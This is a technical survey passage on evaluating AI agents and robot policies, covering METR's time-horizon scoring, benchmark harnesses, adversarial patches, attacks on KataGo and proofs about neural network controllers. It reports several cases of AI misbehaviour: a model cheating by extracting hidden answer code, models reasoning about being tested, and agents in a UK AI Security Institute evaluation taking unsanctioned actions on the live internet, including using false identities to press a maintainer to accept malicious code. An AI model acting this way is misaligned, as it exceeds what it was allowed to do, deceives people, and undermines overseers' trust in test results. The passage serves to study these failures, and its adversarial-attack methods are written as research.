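In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended mainly on how the evaluators scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

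| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But for someone who wants to delegate work, cheating is a failure whatever the model could have done. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence the rate.

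METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring and the small number of tasks that penalize mistakes. Errors that an agent can undo do not compound as they would for a falling drone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that the company's 80% horizon on real internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

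METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. One of the added tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good results on tasks that a program can check are therefore weak evidence of how models will perform on tasks that need judgement.

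### The harness as part of the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of new tasks in which an agent must work out the rules and goal of an abstract, turn-based game by acting, without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on unpublished games, a difference due mostly to the harness.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every provider's model. As a game goes on, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

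| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but barely affects them in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets from a product with those features, so neither column should be taken as the model's true ability.

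Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Sol's score also depended on the harness, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to retained reasoning and compression.

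The system under test is therefore the model together with its harness. Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of a moved camera depended on whether the robot had a second camera. A company that changes how its agent stores notes has a new system to test, as Waymo does after a software update. AgentPerturb and the study by Rabanser and colleagues each used one harness per benchmark, so their rankings could change with a different harness.

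### Evaluation awareness and tests that reached real systems

A robot policy may depend on how the laboratory looks, but a language model can also infer that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 10% of the cases it takes to be real. Testers will measure a rate of 2%, and users will experience 10%. More test runs would narrow the confidence interval around 2% but would not move it closer to 10%.

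The bias can also go the other way, because an agent that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise may attack it more readily. This possibility makes a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) harder to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

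Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%), but the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, interval 11% to 35%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%, interval 0.5% to 15%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

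All these intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not fully independent because one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents broke the rules with correct instructions. The 8% describes this evaluation and cannot serve as an estimate for the versions that the public uses. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, and calls the evidence mixed.

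The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding monitors that watch evaluations as they run and can block actions.

OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation earlier that month, and OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It measures whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The strength of the Astra result depends on the number of cases. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 30 cases would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. A model might also recognise a scenario that resembles a widely reported incident and behave better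 in it than elsewhere.

### Stated confidence as an alarm

An agent can report its own confidence in words, which a robot's motor policy cannot do. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task and measured two properties of these ratings.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. The researchers group runs by stated confidence and compute

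1 − Σ (n_b/N)·|ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where group b has n_b of the N runs, an actual success rate of ȳ_b and a mean confidence of c̄_b. Discrimination is an AUROC, here the probability that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one. An agent that succeeds in 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.5, so as an alarm it is useless.

Newer models were better calibrated. Their confidence had also generally become better at distinguishing successes from failures on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. There was no such general improvement on GAIA, where agents browse the web and work with files, and some of the newest models did worse there. Even if confidence distinguished successes from failures well, false alarms would still be a problem when failures are rare. Confidence stated after the task also comes too late to stop a refund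 the agent has already issued.

Doubt expressed in the agent's reasoning during the task could instead trigger an alarm. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the reasoning contained no hint that a value or an answer might be wrong, so this alarm would have missed at least those 27 failures. In all 30, the reasoning contained no suggestion that the input had been altered. The most common error, in 13 cases, was accepting a false value and using it to the end. The audit covered only one model. It included no successful runs, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate or how often doubt leads to recovery.

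Agents could also abstain by stopping or asking for help. In the five models for which Xu and colleagues compared all twelve families, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon, even though an agent could recover by asking for what was missing. One likely reason is that the agents often went ahead without asking.

KnowNo, as described in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), uses a calibrated threshold to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes possible next actions, and conformal prediction narrows them to a set. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. Like other conformal guarantees, KnowNo's no longer holds when conditions shift. According to the same paper, robots also cannot detect some failures themselves,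 such as a misunderstood instruction or a misidentified object. A robot that has mistaken salt for sugar may be left with a single action in its set, in which case it will act without asking.

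## Adversarial inputs to vision systems and control policies

Fog, floods and faulty tool descriptions can make a learned system fail even if nobody knows how its network works. An attacker who does know can use that knowledge to pick the one input, among millions of harmless ones, that makes it fail.

### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a network fail. The worst such input is x + δ*, where δ* maximises the loss over the allowed set Δ, as in the drone example:

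δ* = arg max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

In one common version, Δ contains every change δ that alters each pixel by at most a small amount ε. For an adversarial patch, δ can alter pixels by any amount, but only within a small region.

Nobody can try every change in Δ, so testers usually follow the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss. In projected gradient search, the tester nudges every pixel in its loss-raising direction, trims any change that exceeds the limits, recalculates the gradient and repeats. One step is

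δ ← Π[δ + η·sign(∇loss)]

where η is the step size and Π is the trimming, or projection, back into Δ. If the search finds an input on which the network fails, the weakness is certain. If it finds none, a better search still might, and only a mathematical proof of robustness can rule that out.

A linear model shows why this search does much more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the model's score is Σwᵢxᵢ and each of n inputs may change by ε in either direction. The worst choice of directions shifts the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With random directions, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only ε·√(Σwᵢ²). If the weights are all the same size, the worst-case shift is √n times the typical random shift. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input for VLA models, contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. Many real networks, though nonlinear, are close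 to linear over very small input changes.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the effects of random and optimised patches on OpenVLA in the four simulated LIBERO suites. Each patch covered about 5% of the camera image. OpenVLA failed 25% of its runs with no patch, 47% with a patch of random noise and 100% with an optimised patch. Covering part of the view with noise therefore accounted for about 22 percentage points of the increase, and optimising the patch accounted for the other 53.

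In *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), isolated noisy pixels scattered over the whole image made OpenVLA fail 85% of the time, while an optimised patch that imitated a small object made it fail about 75% of the time. These figures don't show that random noise is the stronger attack, because the patch affected only a small part of the image.

### From pixels to printed objects

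A digital attack edits the image itself. An attacker who cannot do that has to place something in the camera's view. From 2017 onwards, researchers showed that printed patches and stickers on road signs caused image classifiers to make errors. These early studies mostly scored classifiers on single photographs or video frames, and none used the classifier's output to steer a car.

A printed object looks different from every angle and distance and under every lamp. The printer also shifts its colours, and a robot's arm may hide part of it. Testers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many views:

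max over δ in Δ of E[loss(f(T(x, δ)), y)]

where T is a randomly chosen way of placing and photographing the object. The best pattern for this average is usually weaker on any one view than a pattern made for that view alone.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface texture of a ball with a radius of 3 cm in this way, varying its rotation, apparent size, brightness and contrast. They then tested a physical copy on a real two-armed robot, where success on five tasks fell by about four-fifths as much as in simulation. In simulation, success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball and by 14 to 19 when only one could. A ball with a radius of 5 cm did less harm because it often extended beyond the edge of the image.

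Even when a physical attack works on one frame, the machine may not fail, because it may read later frames correctly. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 15 metres per second and can read the sign from 60 metres away. It needs about 19 metres to brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it has 41 metres, or about 27 frames from a 10 Hz camera, in which to read the sign before it must brake. A sticker on the sign appears in every frame, so the errors are not independent and the car may well misread all 27. If each frame instead had an independent 85% chance of being misread, the chance of misreading all of them would be about 1%.

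Robot arms can also recover from brief disruption. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that an older type of patch pushed a simulated arm off course only briefly, and the arm typically recovered. Their own patch kept disturbing the arm, which made repeated detours and often ran out of time. This patch did less harm on the short, tightly constrained movements of the Spatial suite than on the Long suite. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the arm correcting small deviations before the task ended.

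### What counts as a successful attack

Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a physical arm that OpenVLA controlled. They mounted an 18 cm square sheet facing the overhead camera and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

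There are at least three ways to compute an "attack success rate" from these results. Let s₀ be the task success rate without the patch and s₁ the rate with it.

| Definition | Formula | Bottle task | Tiger task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 1 − s₁ | 88% | 92% |
| Absolute drop | s₀ − s₁ | 60 points | 50 points |
| Relative drop | (s₀ − s₁)/s₀ | 83% | 86% |

The attack on the tiger task looks stronger by raw failure and relative drop, while the attack on the bottle task looks stronger by absolute drop. Raw failure also counts failures the patch did not cause, since the arm failed 28% of bottle runs without it. An absolute drop does not show how much success is left. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the ball lowered the success rate of a policy called RDT by about 32 percentage points in tidy scenes and 31 in cluttered ones. RDT still completed about a quarter of its tasks in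 the tidy scenes, but only about 2% in the cluttered ones.

Wang and colleagues count every failed task as a successful attack, and also use a version that gives the attack partial credit when the robot finishes late. In simulation, they report an attack success rate of 12% for an earlier method on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the first definition, because Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails about 48% of those tasks with no patch. Perhaps the 12% counts only the runs that OpenVLA would otherwise have completed, or perhaps the two teams used different versions of the policy.

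The drop on the physical arm is too large to plausibly be due to chance. For the bottle task, the 95% intervals for the success rate are 58% to 83% without the patch and 6% to 24% with it. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested the arm with an ordinary printed sheet in the same place. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did include this control in simulation, where an ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. If a harmless sheet had a similar effect on the real arm, it would account for about a quarter of the 60-point drop.

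Han and colleagues adapted an older attack to work without access to the network's internals, and it reached an attack success rate of 42.3%. That is less than three points above the rate for the same control, the ordinary picture, so the optimisation achieved almost nothing.

### Attacks on VLA models and what they require

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, change and repeat. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, such as the robot's predicted actions, and has to estimate useful changes by trying many inputs. Several of the VLA studies use attacks that fall between these two types.

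| Study | What the attacker can use | Policy and setting | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | All weights | OpenVLA, simulated | 5 per task | About 75% failure with an object-like patch, 100% with a patch on the arm |
| Xu and colleagues | Weights of the image and text encoders | OpenVLA, simulated | 50 per task, repeated with three random seeds | 100% failure, against 25% with no patch |
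| Wang and colleagues | Internal data such as attention maps, and the first 30 steps of a run | OpenVLA, simulated | 100 per task | 81% failure |
| Wang and colleagues | Internal data and the start of a run | OpenVLA, physical arm | 50 per condition on two tasks | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| Han and colleagues | Predicted actions only | OpenVLA, simulated | Four suites of ten tasks | 86% failure, against 39.5% with an ordinary picture |
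| Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | π0 and RDT, simulated | 10 seeds on each of 13 tasks | Success fell by 31 to 40 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | π0 and RDT, physical robot | Five tasks | Success fell by 32 and 26 points |

The patches, baselines and definitions differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Yan and colleagues do not report how often their system fails without an attack, and Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball. Some of Yang's success rates, such as 83%, cannot come from ten single trials, so the number of episodes per seed is unclear.

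Patch size also matters. Han and colleagues, who had full access to the weights, found only a modest effect when their patch covered 1% of the image or less. The failure rate rose to 77% at 2% coverage and 99% at 5%. Any claim that a policy resists patches therefore needs to include the patch size.

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much the attacker's knowledge affects failure rates, because they varied that knowledge while keeping the attack method fixed. The attacker had either the encoders of the policy under attack or only the general-purpose base model that developers had fine-tuned to make that policy. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites.

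| Policy | No patch | Noise patch | Patch made from the base model | Patch made from the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 75% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 30% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 24% | 46% |

Every attack was weaker without access to the exact policy. Against π0, a patch made from the base model was less than five points more effective than random noise. Access to the task data mattered much less, since patches made on the Spatial suite still caused OpenVLA to fail every run in the other three suites.

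The two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, also had a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. A single physical object would not appear to the cameras as two separate patches, so the figures for these policies could be too high or too low for a real object.

Xu and colleagues noticed that their optimised patches often looked like robot arms. They suggest that the image encoders overfit to the arm, which takes up much of the view in nearly every training image. π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, which might explain why it was more robust to the patches. Yan and colleagues found that a patch attached to the simulated arm made OpenVLA fail in every run, which is consistent with overfitting to the arm. But the three policies differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train the same policy with and without the extra camera views.

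Attacks that use only a policy's outputs don't need its weights, but they take many queries. By default, Han and colleagues allowed about 205,000 queries for each patch, which would take over nine hours on OpenVLA at about 6 Hz. Anyone can do this with a downloaded policy, but a company that hosts a policy on its own servers could limit the number of queries or notice the pattern.

Han and colleagues also tried a printed patch on a physical arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop in this demonstration. However, they tested only one task and gave no trial count, so the demonstration provides no estimate of how often the attack works. The "physical" columns in their main results also report simulator tests,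 with patches they made using a model trained on real robot data.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to a network's training data. Xu and colleagues applied it only to OpenVLA's image encoder, the part that turns the camera image into numbers for the language model. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v a clean image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch, they trained E to minimise

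½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to its original output. The second makes its output on a patched image resemble the original output on the clean version. New patches were generated throughout training, and the search was restarted from time to time so that the encoder would not learn to ignore just one pattern.

They then tested three kinds of optimised patch. One attacks the encoder and is the kind they had used in training. The other two come from earlier work and attack the robot's predicted actions or the direction of its movement.

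| Input to OpenVLA | Failure before fine-tuning | Failure after |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Patch attacking the encoder | 100% | 65.8% |
| Patch attacking movement direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Patch attacking predicted actions | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from random noise but lowered performance on clean images by about 1.5 points. It helped much less against optimised patches. It removed 34 of the about 75 points that the patch attacking the encoder had added to the failure rate, and only 19 of the 72 points added by the patch attacking predicted actions.

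Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. With the encoder patch in view, failure on the Spatial suite fell from 100% to 39%. On the Long suite it fell only to 91%, although the fine-tuned policy failed 49% of those tasks even without a patch. The defence would have looked almost perfect if tested only with random noise, and much better than it was if tested only on short tasks.

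Xu and colleagues do not state whether they made new patches against the fine-tuned encoder or reused those made against the original. Experiments with the board game Go show that this difference can matter a great deal.

### Opponents that beat KataGo

Another agent in the same environment, such as an opponent in a game, can attack a policy without altering an image, by making ordinary moves that lead the policy into situations it handles badly. Researchers call such an agent an adversarial policy.

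Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run KataGo's network on any board position but did not use its weights. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. On each turn it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

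Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second adversary, trained against that protected version, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the version without the passing rule when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

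The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. This is good evidence that it exploits a specific flaw in KataGo, since a stronger Go player would have beaten the amateurs too.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

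KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the architecture.

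| Defence | Old adversary's win rate | Newly trained adversary | Computation for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions | 0% | Won 92% | 8% of what the defence used |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | Won 81%, with KataGo examining 512 positions per move | Under 5% of what the defended program used |
| Vision transformer | Not applicable | Ring attacks still worked | Not compared here |

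None of the three withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look minor to people, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo's training on some shapes did not carry over reliably to others. In one quite different attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recovering. That adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

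The defences gave some protection. The best new attack on KataGo's May 2024 network won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, well below the original adversary's results. Wang and colleagues had also found that retraining their adversary took more computation per unit of win rate after KataGo was trained on ring positions. Adversarial training therefore increased the computation needed for an attack, though attacks still took far less than building the defence.

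### Why only a new attack tests a defence

Let f_d be the defended network and δ_old an attack that someone made against the original network. Because δ_old is just one member of the allowed set,

loss(f_d(x + δ_old), y) ≤ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_d(x + δ), y)

A defence can reduce an existing attack's success rate to zero and leave the success rate of the strongest possible attack as high as before. This happened with KataGo, whose win rate against the old adversary reached 100% before a retrained adversary beat it. An adaptive attack searches again with knowledge of the defence, so it estimates the strongest attack's success rate, which is the rate that matters if attackers can adapt.

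The same reasoning applies to OpenVLA. If Xu and colleagues reused their old patches, the 65.8% failure rate after fine-tuning is a lower limit on the worst case, and a new search might push it back towards 100%. If they made new patches, the figure is a better estimate, though its accuracy still depends on how good the search was. Either way, the worst-case failure rate is at least 65.8%, so the result is evidence that the model remains vulnerable, but it does not measure how much protection fine-tuning provides.

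Wang, Han and colleagues tested two defences against adversarial patches, compressing or blurring the camera images before OpenVLA received them. The average failure rate fell only from 81.0% to 79.2% with compression and to 80.2% with blur. Because patches made without regard to these defences still worked, an attacker would have no reason to adapt, and an adaptive test isn't needed to show that the defences fail.

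No one can say how long the attacker in an adaptive test should search, so Tseng and colleagues report the computation that each attack needed. "An attacker with 5% of our computing budget wins 81% of games" is more useful than "the defence failed", because a developer can compare that budget with the computation a real attacker could obtain. Similar figures for robot policies would include how many queries the attacker made and how much access it had.

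### Do these attacks overstate the real risk?

Many attacks assume an intruder who has a network's weights and can edit its camera images. Someone with that much control over a robot could send it false commands instead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues make the same point about another team's attack on KataGo, which inserted moves the program had not chosen. They note that an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves could make it resign. By this standard, digital attacks on pixels are useful for studying networks but are poor guides to what criminals would do.

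The objection is weaker against patches. OpenVLA's weights are public, so an attacker who knows that a robot runs it does not need to break in. The printed patch and the textured ball both worked on physical robots. Han and colleagues needed only predicted actions, and their patches can pass for ordinary pictures, so a person in the room might not notice anything wrong.

Evidence from Go suggests that an attack developed against one system can work against others. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the ring attack by hand after studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by other people, without access to its network or help from a computer. The automatic adversary did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It kept playing as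 if its opponent were KataGo, whereas a person who understood the weakness could adapt the attack.

The evidence for robots is much more limited. The physical tests covered a few tasks on research policies, and the researchers chose where to put the object. In the best-documented test, the sheet stayed roughly facing the camera, and the attacker needed internal data from the policy. None of the studies describes an attack outside a laboratory.

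It also helps to separate the factors in the risk:

P(harm) = P(attack) × P(task failure | attack) × P(harm | task failure)

The studies estimate only the middle factor, and mostly under conditions that favour the attacker. An arm that freezes above a basket of bread fails its task without hurting anyone, but the same freeze could be dangerous in a robot supporting a patient. A hospital using such a robot would need to know how often a patch causes a dangerous movement or stop, and a task failure rate does not distinguish those from harmless delays.

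## Mathematical proofs about neural network controllers

When an adaptive attack fails, a longer search might still have succeeded. A verifier, a program that reasons about a whole set of inputs at once, can sometimes settle the matter. It takes in a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P of the output, and tries to decide whether

f(x) satisfies P for every x in X

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X for which P fails) or, if it runs out of time, neither. Often X contains every input within some distance of a given input x₀, and P requires the network to give the same answer as it does for x₀. A network for which this is proved has certified robustness at x₀. The proof covers all the inputs in X, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many.

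### Bounds and splits

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a tiny network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The output is simply |x|, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this from the network's parts.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes limits on the possible values layer by layer through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1. It assumes both ReLUs can equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

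Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first is always 0, and again y is at most 1. The two halves cover all of X, which completes the proof. If the bound on one half were still too loose, the verifier would split that half again.

Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Linear bound propagation puts a straight line above each ReLU instead of a single number. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

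ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate, so verifiers still have to split.

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem. In practice, a verifier can rule out many cases early. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs (checking the on and off cases separately) often settled all the others.

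### ACAS Xu: checking single decisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its rules in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

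Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of an early prototype.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexample for 35 |
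| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proof for all |
| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 timeout |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining the network.

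Reluplex also tested robustness at five inputs. At one, it found a counterexample when each input value could change by up to 0.05, but proved robustness when the limit was 0.025. At another, a proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1, so proofs over larger sets of inputs can take far longer.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 41 proofs in the table's first row took 2.7 hours each on average. In the 2026 verification competition, the leading tools settled many ACAS Xu checks within a few seconds, although they also had newer hardware.

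### ACAS Xu: checking a whole encounter

Even if a proof shows that the system always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, the aircraft could still collide because the turn comes too late or a later advisory reverses it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the prototype in closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least prevent collisions under these easy conditions.

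They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation with no vertical separation left. They divided these states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated which states could have led there one second earlier and kept those in which the networks would have given the advisory needed to reach the group. They repeated this until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins. To make the calculation finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before each run of a network.

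The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Such cases still ended in near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft began at different altitudes. They found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so most batches contained none.

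A proof does exist for a narrower case, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It required 3.7 million checks and took about 32 minutes, and it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. The original system could still fail at 964 feet per second.

### Why bounds grow over time

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of initial states. At each control step, they bound the commands the controller could give, then use the equations of motion to bound the next states. The result, called a reachable set, contains every state the machine could be in and usually some that it could not. If this set contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe under the model.

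Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it by u = −x/2, which halves the distance. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between x and u and treats them as independent, as it did with the two ReLUs. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bound on the new position, x + u, is ±1.5. After ten steps the bound is about ±58 metres, although the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

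Modern tools preserve much of this link with linear or polynomial formulas, which slows the growth. But every control step can add error, so controllers that act frequently are hard to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, updating its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in total. The tool CORA completed the proof only after its developers cut each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length.

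An invariant set can avoid the growth. In the car example, any x between −1 and 1 leads to a next value between −0.5 and 0.5, which is inside the original range, so a proof about one step covers all later steps. Finding a suitable set is hard for a complicated machine. One approach is to train another network to describe the set, then verify that network together with the controller and the equations of motion.

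### Results from the 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP compares tools for closed-loop verification. Its 2026 neural network category had 12 benchmarks, with networks of no more than 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. CORA settled 21 of its 23 test cases, counting the reduced cart-pole problem, by proving 14 and finding violations in 7. No tool solved a spacecraft docking task, even though its simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's safety rule, which limits speed as a nonlinear function of distance.

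The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. On a robot navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

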